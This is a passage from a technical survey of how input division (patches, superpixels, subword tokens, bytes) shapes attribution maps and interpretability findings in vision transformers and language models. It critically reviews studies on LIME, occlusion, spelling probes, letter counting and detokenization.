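|---|---|---|---|
| **Comprehensiveness (higher is better)** | | | |
| LIME | 0.244 | 0.236 | 0.244 |
| Attention flow | 0.160 | 0.223 | 0.259 |
| PCA | 0.206 | 0.209 | 0.256 |
| **Sufficiency (lower is better)** | | | |
| LIME | 0.543 | 0.591 | 0.520 |
| Attention flow | 0.664 | 0.685 | 0.558 |
| PCA | 0.710 | 0.691 | 0.592 |

Attention flow and PCA beat LIME on comprehensiveness only in the superpixel model. LIME did better on sufficiency in all three models, although its lead over attention flow shrank from 0.121 with squares to 0.038 with superpixels. The paper's abstract claims significantly more faithful attributions, but the superpixel maps beat LIME only on comprehensiveness.

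The results with random cells are mixed on whether the shape of the regions matters. Random cells raise attention flow's comprehensiveness from 0.160 to 0.223, nearly two thirds of the rise to 0.259 achieved with regions that follow the image's content. They barely affect PCA's comprehensiveness (0.206 and 0.209), and they make attention flow's sufficiency slightly worse. In three of the four comparisons, most or all of the improvement appears only when the regions follow the content of the image.

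### Why the three models are hard to compare

The models differ in their weights, and any explanation will get a high comprehensiveness score on a model that loses confidence easily. LIME offers a partial check because it scored the same regions in every model. Its comprehensiveness hardly varied, which suggests that none of the models was much more fragile than the others. Its sufficiency varied more, from 0.520 to 0.591, so differences in the weights may still affect the comparison.

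A cleaner experiment looks possible, because the random-cell model's accuracy rose slightly, by 0.003, on square patches. Someone could divide the same image into random cells and into squares, run both versions through that model, and compare the attribution maps. Since the weights would be identical, the comparison would isolate the effect of shape, though not of superpixels, which lowered the same model's accuracy by 0.16.

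The deletion test also has a problem, because it removes regions of unequal size. Aasan and colleagues measured the effect of removing the top 1, 5, 20 and 50 per cent of each map. One of 64 equal LIME regions covers 1.6 per cent of the image, so the 1 per cent cut is smaller than a single region. One of 196 square patches covers 0.5 per cent, and a superpixel can cover a single leaf or most of the sky. Removing a larger area usually lowers the output more, so the test favours maps whose top regions are large.

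The superpixel model may also divide an altered image differently from the original, because its tokenizer merges uniform areas and a blanked-out area is uniform. Part of the change in output could then come from the new division rather than from the missing content.

### Later tokenizers

Two later papers improved the accuracy of models that use adaptive tokens but did not test whether these tokens improve attribution. In *Superpixel Tokenization for Vision Transformers*, Lew, Jang and colleagues (2024) compute features for every pixel, then combine them within each superpixel by taking their average and maximum. Of their three model sizes, the largest beat the SPiT model of the same size by 1.9 percentage points on ImageNet, and the middle one beat its SPiT counterpart by 5.9. Their results cover classification, transfer to other datasets and segmentation.

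Aasan, Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Hierarchical Visual Tokenization*, let the model learn how to divide the image. A small convolutional network computes features for each pixel, and similar neighbours merge step by step until the whole image is one region. The method then selects regions from this hierarchy using a statistical criterion that weighs accuracy of description against complexity. An existing transformer with 16-pixel patches can be fine-tuned to use these regions, and its ImageNet accuracy rose from 82.6 to 83.9 per cent. The experiments cover classification, segmentation and conversion to vector graphics. Good segmentation shows that the regions follow objects, but the attribution score for an accurately outlined region can still be misleading.

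When an image is divided into adaptive regions, a pixel-level gradient map leaves out any effect a pixel has by changing the division. Changing a pixel's colour can move it into a different region, which alters the tokens. The merging rule chooses the single most similar neighbour, and the gradient is calculated with that choice held fixed.

### Patches as large as the image

Changing the patch size is a simpler way to alter a model's input. In *Effect of Patch Size on Fine-Tuning Vision Transformers*, Dehghan, Woitek and Mahbod (2026) fine-tuned transformers on twelve medical datasets with patch sizes from 1 to 28. On the five larger sets of two-dimensional images, average accuracy (balanced across classes) was 79.33 per cent with 2-pixel patches and 70.31 per cent with 28-pixel patches. On the two small sets, patch size made no consistent difference.

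Dehghan and colleagues also compared attention maps from the final layer at patch sizes 2 and 28. The small-patch maps concentrated on diagnostically relevant areas, while the large-patch maps were uniform. The researchers suggest that localized attention helps the model extract useful features.

However, the images in this comparison are only 28 pixels wide. The model splits each image into 196 patches when they are 2 pixels wide, but a single 28-pixel patch covers the whole image. Attention then has only one patch to weight, so the map must be uniform whether the model's prediction is right or wrong.

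Every image shown is also one that the 28-pixel model got wrong and the 2-pixel model got right, so we can't tell from the comparison whether focused maps go with correct answers in general. The 28-pixel model's errors have another likely cause. Its embedding reduces the 2,352 colour values in each patch to 384 numbers, so it can lose fine detail before attention begins.

A further experiment in the same paper provides a better starting point. On abdominal CT slices, this time 224 pixels wide, a smaller transformer reached 77.77 per cent accuracy with 4-pixel patches and 77.21 per cent with 32-pixel patches. The first model processes 3,136 patches per slice, and the second processes 49. Comparing their attribution maps would show how finer patches affect an explanation when accuracy barely changes.

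### Sliding a blank square over a tennis ball

Changing the size of the scored unit can change what an attribution map shows, even when the model stays the same. The sliding-patch method moves a blank square across an image and records how far the class probability falls at each position. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tried it with squares from 5 to 53 pixels wide on two images of a tennis ball against a black background. The ball was 19 pixels wide in one image and 84 in the other. Their classifiers were convolutional networks, which have no patch grid like a transformer's, so the effects came from the sliding square.

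For the large ball, the maps were blank with squares of 5, 17 and 29 pixels. Even the 29-pixel square hides only about 15 per cent of the ball, and the rest was enough for the classifier. The blank maps correctly show that no single square of these sizes is necessary for the label, but a reader could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the ball doesn't matter.

The marked area for the small ball grew with the square until it was far larger than the ball. This happens because a square of width $p$ overlaps an object of width $s$ at $p + s - 1$ positions along each axis. If each position gets its own score, the mark for a 19-pixel ball can be up to 23 pixels wide with a 5-pixel square and up to 71 pixels wide with a 53-pixel square.

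On photographs, even a small change in the square's width can matter. Bansal and colleagues took 1,735 ImageNet images and changed the width from 53 pixels to 52 or 54. The maps looked nearly the same, but for ordinary classifiers the error in locating the object varied by about 10 per cent of its average. Measuring this error requires drawing a sharp boundary from a smooth map, so small changes in the scores can move the boundary noticeably.

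Attribution scores still depend on how the image is divided, even when the removed part is filled with realistic content. In *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020) replaced each square with samples from a model that predicts it from its surroundings. They point out that a part scores highly only if it is both relevant and hard to predict. A single pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours, so its score will be low even if it belongs to the object that matters.

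Yi and colleagues chose squares of 8 by 8 pixels because these gave maps that were easy to understand, and divided each square's score equally among its pixels. They found that the most attractive size varies from image to image, and suggest trying several. Trying several sizes is sensible for exploring a model, but it lets an analyst keep the map that best fits their expectations.

### How LIME's regions change its explanation

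LIME is less prone to blank maps because it removes many regions at once. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if any part of a ball is visible and 0 otherwise. If the ball is one region, LIME gives it a weight of 1. If the ball is split into two, removing either half alone has no effect, but random masks sometimes remove both. If each region is present half the time and all masks count equally, each half gets a weight of 1/2. With four parts, each gets only 1/8, so the ball's total drops to 1/2 and the ball looks less important, even though the model hasn't changed.

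The regions usually come from an algorithm that doesn't use the model. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) describes LIME's default algorithm, Quick-Shift, which treats each pixel as a point with three colour coordinates and two position coordinates and finds dense clusters of these points. *LIMEcraft* (2021) notes that the resulting superpixels sometimes contain parts of different objects, which then get a single score. Noise in the image can also change the superpixels, so an explanation may change even if the model responds to the noisy image as it did to the original.

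*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* tested how much the algorithm that divides the image into superpixels affects LIME's explanations of a network that detects malaria in images of blood cells. The researchers used 85 infected cells that the network had classified correctly, each with one visible sign of the parasite. For each cell, they measured the overlap between LIME's top region and the area that people had marked as relevant, where 1 means that the two areas coincide.

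| Superpixel algorithm | Mean overlap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quick-Shift, default settings | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quick-Shift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact-Watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The network was the same in every row, so the large differences come from the segmentation. They don't show which explanation was most faithful, because overlap with human marks measures plausibility. The researchers had also tuned every method except default Quick-Shift to maximize that overlap. Tuning alone raised Quick-Shift from 0.52 to 0.89, a gain larger than the gap between tuned Quick-Shift and the best algorithm.

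The ranking doesn't carry over to other images either. The malaria researchers expected Compact-Watershed to do worse on large, uneven features because it produces small regions of similar size. *Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that, on sonar images, Quick-Shift captured parts of the target that SLIC missed. This comparison was visual, so it is weak evidence for Quick-Shift, but it counts against a universal ranking.

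The number of regions also matters. Bansal and colleagues scored LIME's maps by adding pixels to a blank image in order of importance and tracking the class probability. Changing the number of superpixels made the average score vary 130.5 times as much as changing the random seed, which determines the masks. This ratio probably overstates the difference for a single image, because averaging over many images cancels most of the random variation between masks but not a consistent effect of region size. They also found that a new seed alone could visibly change LIME's map for an individual image.

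*LIMEcraft* lets people draw or correct the regions themselves, and reports better results than automatic segmentation when features are noisy or partly hidden. Regions drawn by an expert are easier to interpret, and a doctor can outline a particular lesion to see its score. But LIME can only score the regions it receives. If the model relies on a scanner mark that the expert included in a large background region, the explanation will give the whole background a high score without identifying the mark.

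## Features that lie inside a single token

A gradient can pass back through a patch embedding to a single pixel, but it can't reach a letter inside a token. The tokenizer turns "grand" into a number, and the model uses that number to look up a row in its embedding table. All further calculation starts from that row, so no input variable represents any of the five letters.

On paper the two steps look alike. Let $W$ be the embedding table, with one row per token in the vocabulary, and let $o$ be a list that has a 1 at the token's number and a 0 everywhere else. Then

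$$z = Ex \ \ \text{(patch)} \qquad\qquad z = W^\top o \ \ \text{(token)}$$

If $g$ is again the gradient of the output with respect to $z$, the chain rule gives $E^\top g$ for the pixels and $Wg$ for the token. The list $Wg$ has one entry for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the row of $W$ for "grand" is (2, 0), the row for "grant" is (0, 1), and $g$ is (1, 3). Their entries in $Wg$ are 2 and 3, so the predicted effect of replacing "grand" with "grant" is to raise the output by about 1. This estimate is for exchanging whole tokens and has no term for the "d", and $W$ can have very different rows for two tokens that differ in one letter.

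Gradient methods for text usually score the coordinates of each token's embedding and, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) notes, combine those scores into one per token. An embedding may have hundreds of coordinates, but none corresponds to a particular letter. The software library *Interpreto* (2025) lets users choose between scores for tokens, words and sentences, but scoring a letter within a token requires another approach.

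### Deleting a letter from "development"

The obvious alternative is to delete the letter, run the model again and see how the output changes. The trouble is that the tokenizer also runs again. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) prints the results for "development", which is normally a single token:

| Edit | New spelling | New tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two letters | develpoment | de, vel, p, oment |
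| Delete one letter | develoment | de, vel, oment |
| Insert one letter | develfopment | dev, elf, op, ment |

Deleting the "p" replaces one familiar token with three pieces, and it moves every later token two places along. A change in the output could come from the missing letter or from the new split. To separate the two, an analyst can add a third input, in which the word keeps its correct spelling but enters the model in three pieces. Writing $v$ for the model's output,

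$$v(\text{whole}) - v(\text{misspelled}) = \underbrace{v(\text{whole}) - v(\text{split})}_{\text{new split}} + \underbrace{v(\text{split}) - v(\text{misspelled})}_{\text{missing letter}}$$

If the three outputs were 0.90 for the whole word, 0.65 for the split word and 0.60 for the misspelled one, the deletion would lower the output by 0.30, but 0.25 of that would come from the split.

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) uses a control of this kind. The word "young" is one token, but the typo "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg", so the researchers also fed the model the correctly spelled word as "y" and "oung". They chose at random among the splits with the same number of tokens as the typo. A different split could change the output, and therefore the effect measured for the letter. Even with a perfect control, the last term compares different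 rows of the embedding table, so it measures the effect of replacing some tokens with others rather than the effect of a letter.

The size of the problem depends on the tokenizer. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, found that tokenizers with whole-word tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typos, because one wrong character can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Tokenizers with smaller units kept their splits more consistent. The same letter in the same sentence can therefore look more important in one model than in another just because deleting it breaks up a longer token.

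### Where a model stores spelling

Many language models can spell, although they don't receive letters as input. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) showed three examples such as "hello : h e l l o" to four models of about seven billion parameters and asked them to spell out single tokens of five or more letters. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41 per cent of its tokens without error. Amber-6.7B, which has a much smaller vocabulary, spelled 58.86 per cent without error.

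To find out where this ability comes from, they trained a separate probe on the embeddings for each of the first five letter positions. Each probe was a small neural network with 26 outputs, one per letter. It learned from 90 per cent of the tokens and was tested on the rest. To get an unseen token right, it had to find a pattern shared by the embeddings of tokens with the same letter in that position. In the three models with large vocabularies, the probes identified the first letter more than 80 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell with each later position. Simpler linear probes could not extract the letters.

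Hiraoka and Inui then applied the same kind of probe to the transformer layers, reading the vector just before the letter the model had to produce next. Accuracy was moderate in the early layers, dropped in the middle and then rose sharply at a point they call the breakthrough. The breakthrough came at about 45 per cent of the model's depth in LLaMA3-8B. The probes were almost perfect by the top layers. In three of the four models, the breakthrough came at the layer where attention to the token being spelled was highest.

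They conclude that embeddings encode characters incompletely and that later layers reconstruct the rest. This is plausible, but the two sets of probes don't measure the same thing. When the layer probe predicts the third letter of "token", its input vector comes from a text that already contains "t o", so some of the improvement may come from continuing a familiar sequence of letters rather than retrieving the token's spelling.

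In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) separated the spelling information stored with a word from what a question about its letters adds. They used linear probes on 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One probe read the word's tokens in a sentence with no question about its letters, and another read the last position of a prompt that included such a question. They counted only accuracy beyond what simpler facts about the word, such as its length, would allow. At the word's own tokens, about 70 per cent of this additional accuracy was already available from the embedding.

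When the prompt asked about a letter, a second signal appeared at the end of the prompt, in the later half of the network. Only this signal grew reliably with model size. For the last letter of a word, the smallest model's probe beat the baseline by 0.257 at the end of the prompt and by 0.307 at the word. For the 14-billion-parameter phi-4, the margins were 0.434 and 0.344.

These results give the embedding a larger role than Hiraoka and Inui do, though they also support a late stage. Part of the disagreement may come from the test words. Acharya and colleagues used different words for training and testing, but the two sets could share tokens, so a probe could have learned that a particular final token goes with a particular last letter. They acknowledge this possibility, which would make the embedding appear to hold more general spelling knowledge than it does.

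### How spelling gets into the weights

Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, traced models' knowledge of the characters inside a token to patterns in the training text. They trained small models on altered text, then tested whether a probe could tell from a token's embedding if the token contained a given letter. On ordinary English, the probe was right 66.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

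In one experiment, researchers replaced every letter in the training text with a random one. Accuracy should have dropped to 50 per cent, but with byte pair encoding it was still 58.2 per cent. Byte pair encoding joins some letter pairs early, so token boundaries rarely fall inside those pairs, and the letters in one token affect which tokens are likely to appear next to it. A model that learns which tokens occur together therefore also learns something about their letters. Using whole words as tokens removed this effect, and accuracy was exactly 50.0 per cent.

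English spelling provides further clues. Sato and Sasano cut words into groups of three letters, so that "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". Accuracy was 80.3 per cent for pieces that continued a word and 50.1 per cent for pieces that began one. Earlier letters in a word limit what can follow, and a first piece has none before it. Meaning and grammar help too. In a model with whole words as tokens, stripping endings such as the plural "-s" from the training text lowered accuracy from 61.2 to 58.2 per cent.

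The models in these experiments were small, so large models may use a different mix of clues. But all of these clues come from regularities across the training text. The token "grand" in a prompt only selects a row of the embedding table, and any information the model uses about its spelling comes from the model's weights.

### What a token score means when a model counts letters

Suppose someone asks a model how many r's are in "strawberry", and the tokenizer splits the word into "straw" and "berry". An attribution method can give scores to both pieces and to the "r" in the question. "Berry" could get a high score whether the model found both of its r's, found only one, or had memorized the answer. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that leading models in November 2025 answered the strawberry question correctly but could still get slight variants wrong, and presents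 evidence that developers had trained recent models on that question.

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied letter counting in models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models' answers were close to random guessing among 1, 2 and 3, but probes on the last token of the word recovered the correct count more than 80 per cent of the time in most layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answered "1", the final layer raised the probability of that answer by about 30 percentage points. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the right count and then suppress it.

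The late shift towards a stock answer is well supported by their data, but the claim that the models had the right count is less certain. Longer words tend to contain more repeated letters, so a probe can do well by detecting word length. Acharya and colleagues had the same problem in their own counting task, where probes beat a baseline built from such shortcuts in only 2 of 16 models. After they redesigned the task to remove the shortcuts, probes beat the baseline in 14. Most models therefore seem to hold some information about counts, though probably less than an accuracy of 80 per cent suggests.

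A token's length is a feature that a token score can hide. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although it reads only tokens. The study found that the embedding table holds information about each token's length. Attention heads in the first layer estimate the character count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and correct the estimate when the tokens are longer or shorter than average. The combined output of five heads accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in the true count.

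In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, the next word is "aluminum" and the line already has 42 characters. The earlier words affect whether the model breaks the line both by taking up space and by making "aluminum" the likely next word. A token score adds these effects together. Gurnee and colleagues could separate them because they had located the character count in a six-dimensional part of the model's internal vectors. They changed whether the model broke the line by replacing only that part with the average for a different count. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small model trained on the same task and found that it began breaking lines accurately when a similar representation of the count appeared.

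Scoring the word as a whole is faithful to the model's input, because the model received a token number and no letters. Dividing the token's score among its letters, so that the second "r" had its own score, would add detail that the input did not contain.

People type letters, and both the tokenizer and the model affect the response. To find out whether a misspelled drug name could change a hospital chatbot's answer, the right test is to delete letters from the name and measure the full effect, including any change in how the tokenizer splits it. Even a perfectly faithful token score isn't enough for a researcher who wants to know how the model counted letters, because it doesn't show whether the model used the token's spelling, length or meaning.

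To study how a model spells, researchers can apply attribution to its internal parts instead of its input. Hiraoka and Inui used a version of Integrated Gradients to score single neurons for their effect on each letter the model produced. Switching off the 100 highest-scoring neurons reduced accuracy much more for the third and later letters than for the first two. A result like this helps locate the spelling process, which no score for the token could do.

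### Prefixes that disappear into a token

Prefixes such as "un-" and "anti-" show the same problem with parts of words that carry meaning. Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting subword tokenization*, took an existing list of 2,089 English words with a negative prefix or suffix and sorted each tokenizer's output into three groups. The split is correct if the affix is a token of its own, under-segmented if the affix is part of a longer token, and over-segmented in all other cases. For "anticlinal" they report:

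| Model | Tokens | Group |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, T5 | anti, clin, al | correct |
| GPT-2, GPT-4 | antic, l, inal | under-segmented |
| Llama-2 | ant, ic, l, inal | over-segmented |

Only the split in the first row allows a score for "anti-" alone. In the second, the score for "antic" also covers the "c" of the stem. In the third, the sum of the scores for "ant" and "ic" also includes the "c". Some wrong splits also produce tokens that look like other words. Tokenizers often make "ill" the first token of "illogical", and a reader who sees a high score on "ill" might suppose that the model was responding to the idea of sickness.

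Poor splits harmed the models' answers much less. Truong and colleagues gave three models instructions and two examples, then asked whether each word contained negation. They repeated the test with a hyphen after the prefix, as in "un-intended", which usually forces a correct split. They also tried made-up words such as "dis-roagly". All figures are percentages, and the last three columns give accuracy on words with a negative affix.

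| Model | Correct splits | Normal spelling | With hyphen | Made-up words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.0 | 89.0 | 91.6 | 43.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 65.8 | 76.7 | 95.6 | 57.5 |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 75.0 | 85.5 | 94.8 | 62.7 |

GPT-4's tokenizer made the negative affix a separate token in two thirds of the words, but the model recognized negation in 89 per cent of the words. Truong and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between correct splits and accuracy. The results of the hyphen test seem to suggest that splits do matter, especially for Llama-2. However, a hyphen also draws attention to the prefix, and the test contained only negated words. A fair control would include words like "de-serve", where the first letters only look like a negative prefix.

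The results for made-up words suggest that the models rely heavily on what they have learned about whole words. The tokenizers split the made-up words correctly, yet accuracy was poor, mostly because affixes like "re-" and "di-" are negative only in some words. A model may therefore not treat a prefix as a prefix even when it has its own token. Truong and colleagues also found 330 non-negated words that start or end with a token that looks like a negative affix. Flan-T5 classified 95.8 per cent of them correctly, so it was evidently not reacting to that token alone.

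Truong and colleagues also applied Integrated Gradients to Flan-T5. When the task was to judge whether a word was positive or negative in tone, negative prefixes that reversed the tone of the stem received high scores. When the task was to detect negation, the pieces of the word scored highly but showed no clear pattern. From examples of all three kinds of split, they infer that the model combines the pieces of a word to reach its answer. The heatmaps cover only selected examples, so they illustrate this interpretation but don't test it. If this interpretation is right, the lack of a pattern is unsurprising, because the pieces express the negation together and no single piece has to express it alone.

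### Models that read bytes

Some language models read text as bytes, the units in which computers store it, instead of subword tokens. An English letter takes one byte and a Cyrillic letter takes two. The model still looks up each byte in a table, but a letter now has its own embedding, so a gradient method can score it. Deleting the "p" from "development" removes one of eleven bytes and leaves the other ten unchanged.

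Edman, Sarti and colleagues (2023), in *Are Character-level Translations Worth the Wait?*, ran an attribution study on ByT5, a byte-level model they had trained to translate. For each byte of the translation, they measured the gradient at every byte of the source sentence and of the translation so far, used its norm as the attribution score, and calculated the source's share of the total. This share was high at the start of each new word and then fell quickly, as the model relied more on the letters it had just generated. If ByT5 translated letter by letter, the share should have stayed roughly level within a word. More training data made the drop within words sharper.

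For translations into Russian, the share rose and fell every two bytes, peaking at the first byte of each letter. Byte scores can therefore be finer than a letter, and an analyst has to combine two of them to score one Cyrillic character.

ByT5 apparently organizes much of its work by words, even though nothing in its input marks them as units. Scores for single letters could still be useful when a model copies a string, because each output letter depends on a particular input letter and the scores could show which one. Edman and colleagues replaced proper nouns in the test sentences with random strings of letters, which a translator can only copy. After 400 training examples, ByT5 copied 91 per cent of the strings correctly, against 25 per cent for mT5, its subword counterpart. The published analysis doesn't show which input letter each output letter depends on, because it adds up the scores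 for all the source bytes. It also uses the length of the gradient, which has no sign, so it can't show whether a letter counted for or against an output.

Byte-level models are slow, which is one reason they remain uncommon. ByT5 took five to six times as long as mT5 to translate text. Newer designs save time by grouping bytes inside the model. They usually have one layer that works on bytes, 16 to 32 layers that work on units about the size of words, and a few final layers that return to bytes (Edman and Fraser, 2026, *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*).

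To test how this grouping affects performance, they trained 12-layer models on tasks such as inserting a letter into a word. A model that processed bytes in every layer scored 94.0 per cent, while one that processed words in ten of its layers scored 0.0. Letting the attention in those ten layers operate on bytes again raised the score to 64.0, but doing the same for their other main component, the feed-forward part, raised it only to 1.4. With twice as many layers, most of the grouped models scored above 90 per cent on these tasks, but they still fell behind the pure byte model when the training data was mainly ordinary text.

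Edman and Fraser measured performance and speed, not attribution, but their results suggest a limit on what letter scores can show in models that group bytes. A gradient still reaches every byte, but these models do most of their processing in word-sized units. Differences between the scores of letters in the same word may therefore mainly reflect how the first layers combine them, much as pixel scores inside a patch reflect the filters of the patch embedding. Some designs also place group boundaries according to how predictable the next byte is, so changing one letter can move a boundary and again change how the text is split.

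Ordinary language models sometimes read single bytes as well. Edman and Fraser note that tokenizers typically have no merged tokens for the Amharic script and fall back on bytes, and that models with these tokenizers can solve letter tasks in Amharic almost perfectly. Because an Amharic letter takes up three bytes, one token in the same model may cover a whole English word or a third of an Amharic letter. An analyst who wants to score that letter has to combine several tokens.

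## Features that span several tokens

Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of the four pieces means north or east, and "he" looks like a pronoun. Capitalization also affects the split, so "Hawaii" takes two tokens but "hawaii" takes four. Models usually handle such splits well. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a model learns an implicit vocabulary during training, which maps groups of tokens to units of meaning such as "northeastern", "Neil Young" or "break a leg".

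The early layers combine the pieces of a word or name into one representation, a process called detokenization. This representation usually forms at the last piece, because each position in these models can use information only from itself and earlier positions. At "Space", the model has not yet processed the token that would distinguish "Space Needle" from "Space Station" or "Space Jam". The representation can form earlier if the first pieces already identify the name. Feucht and colleagues point out that "The", "E" and "iff" may be enough to identify the Eiffel Tower.

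An attribution map of the input still gives "northeastern" four scores, and these can be very uneven even if the later layers treat it as one word.

### How the last piece collects the others

Attention has to carry information from the earlier pieces to the last one. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found signs of this in the weights of GPT-2 alone, without running the model on any text. In the first layer, the strength of attention from one position to another depends on a product of two vectors, each the sum of a token embedding and a position vector. Multiplying out the sums gives separate terms, and one of them compares only the two tokens:

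$$\frac{e_i\, W\, e_j^\top}{\sigma_i\, \sigma_j}$$

Here $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the embeddings of the current and the earlier token, $W$ holds the learned weights of one attention head, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are scaling factors. Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token as "iens" and calculated this term with each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary as the earlier token. In one head, "sap" ranked first (forming "sapiens") and "Al" second (forming "Aliens"). When the current token was "Jackson", the top names were Peter, Jesse and Michael. Other terms depend only on position and favour nearby tokens, so the head attends most to likely partners that are close by.

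This analysis covers one layer of one small model and shows where attention tends to go rather than what the model does with the information. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, investigated the latter by intervening in Llama-2-7B. They split words that are normally a single token and compared the vector at the last piece with the vector for the intact word. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, "po" + "or" reached 0.91, but "err" + "or" reached only 0.48.

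They then copied single activations from a successful run into a failed one and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word. When the two words shared their last piece, as "poor" and "error" do, copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, as numbering starts at zero) closed 53 per cent of the gap. When the words shared their first piece, as "folder" and "food" do, copying it closed 1 per cent, while copying the output of the same layer's feed-forward part closed 53 per cent. Attention therefore brings in information about the first piece, and the feed-forward part combines it with the last.

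Ordinary attention between neighbouring words can't explain much of this. Copying the attention output closed 6.2 per cent of the gap in pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", which need no assembly, compared with 50.8 per cent for split words on the same adapted measure. Busigin and Pinter found the two stages in all twelve models they tested. Words split into more pieces take more layers to assemble, with the middle pieces passing information along, but even six-piece words were mostly complete by layer 6 of 32 in Llama-2-7B.

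The model normally reads all of these words as single tokens. *From Tokens to Words* also tests words that the model has to split into several tokens. The researchers took the vector at a word's last token, fed it back to Llama-2-7B as if it were an input embedding, and asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced every token of the original word in 64 per cent of cases. For 22.6 per cent of the words, no layer's vector worked. The model may not store those words as units, or this method may have missed them. Either way, an analyst can't assume that every word split into several tokens becomes a single unit inside the model.

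Models also appear to use the assembled word to answer questions. When the researchers split country names in two, Llama-2-7B still named the capital 88 per cent of the time. Cancelling the few feed-forward updates that matched the country's name reduced this to 41 per cent, compared with 74 per cent when they cancelled the same number of random updates.

### Token erasure

Once the last token of a word represents the whole word, the separate tokens are harder to read from its vector. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to predict nearby tokens, from three positions back to one position ahead, using the vector at one position in one layer. They tested the probes on names in factual prompts that the model completed correctly (5,063 prompts for Llama-2-7B). At the last token of a name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the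 early layers, both for the preceding tokens and for the last token itself. The same drop appeared at the last tokens of ordinary multi-token words, but not at other tokens.

Feucht and colleagues call this effect erasure, but a linear probe fails both when information has disappeared and when the model has recoded it. *From Tokens to Words* got a model to write out all the pieces of many words from a single vector of this kind, so the vector must still determine the pieces. Recoding seems the better description, at least for those words.

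Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into an erasure score for any sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$:

$$\psi = \frac{\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q} \big[\, s(t,-1)\,\delta(t,-1) + s(t,-2)\,\delta(t,-2) \,\big]}{2n+1}$$

The term $\delta(t,i)$ is the fall, from layer 1 to layer 9, in the probability that a probe at position $t$ gives to the correct token $i$ places away. The sign $s$ is +1 if that token belongs to the sequence and −1 if it comes before the sequence. Suppose a word has two pieces, and at the last piece the probability falls by 0.8 for that piece itself and by 0.7 for the first piece. If the three terms for text before the word are each 0.1, the score is (0.8 + 0.7 − 0.3)/5 = 0.24.

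One method reads out a model's implicit vocabulary by cutting documents into the highest-scoring sequences that don't overlap. From 500 Wikipedia articles, it produced about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7B. Of these, 44.9 per cent were multi-token words or names, but the method found fewer than 2 per cent of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8B it produced about 900 sequences, and only 5 per cent were words or names. Many of the others were longer phrases, such as "gold medalists". Llama-3-8B's token vocabulary is four times as large, so fewer words are split into several tokens.

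The score also measures something besides erasure. The two-token word "storm" is among the top sequences for Llama-2-7B, with a score of 0.716, but erasure within a two-token sequence can contribute at most 0.4. The rest must come from the terms for earlier text, which raise the score when that text becomes easier to read. A high score is therefore a useful hint that the model treats a sequence as a unit, but a low score is weak evidence that it doesn't.

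### Where information enters and where it is stored

For the prompt "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", the method in *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives "Catal" an attribution score of 6.16 and "onia" only 1.27. This seems to contradict the expectation that the last piece of a word would score highest if that is where the word comes together.

DePass scores the input tokens. It divides every hidden state (the vector at one position in one layer) into one component per input token, then tracks these components through the model. The component that starts at "Catal" keeps its label when attention carries it to the position of "onia". The score of 6.16 therefore measures the contribution of "Catal" as an input, which is consistent with later layers storing the information at another position.

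Other methods score hidden states, and their results can look very different. Suppose a small model works as follows:

1. The embedding of "Catal" is worth 6 to the output, and that of "onia" is worth 1.
2. The first layer adds a copy of the "Catal" vector to the position of "onia".
3. Later layers read only the position of "onia".

| What the method scores | "Catal" | "onia" |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 6 | 1 |
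| Hidden states after the first layer | 0 | 7 |

Both rows are correct, but anyone who reads the second row as a map of the input would wrongly conclude that the model recognized Catalonia from "onia" and ignored "Catal". Grad-CAM maps from deep layers of a vision transformer can be misread in the same way.

An analyst can also wrongly reject a valid input score. For example, an analyst might see a high score for "Catal", change the hidden state at its position in layer 10, find no effect and conclude that the score was wrong. Busigin and Pinter's results explain why this test can fail. When they replaced the vector at the first piece's position in the input layer, this closed most of the gap between the failed and the successful word. In the models that encode positions by rotating vectors, including Llama-2-7B, the replacement no longer had an effect by about layer 1 or 2, because the last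 piece's hidden state already contained the necessary information.

### Why "Catal" might score more than "onia"

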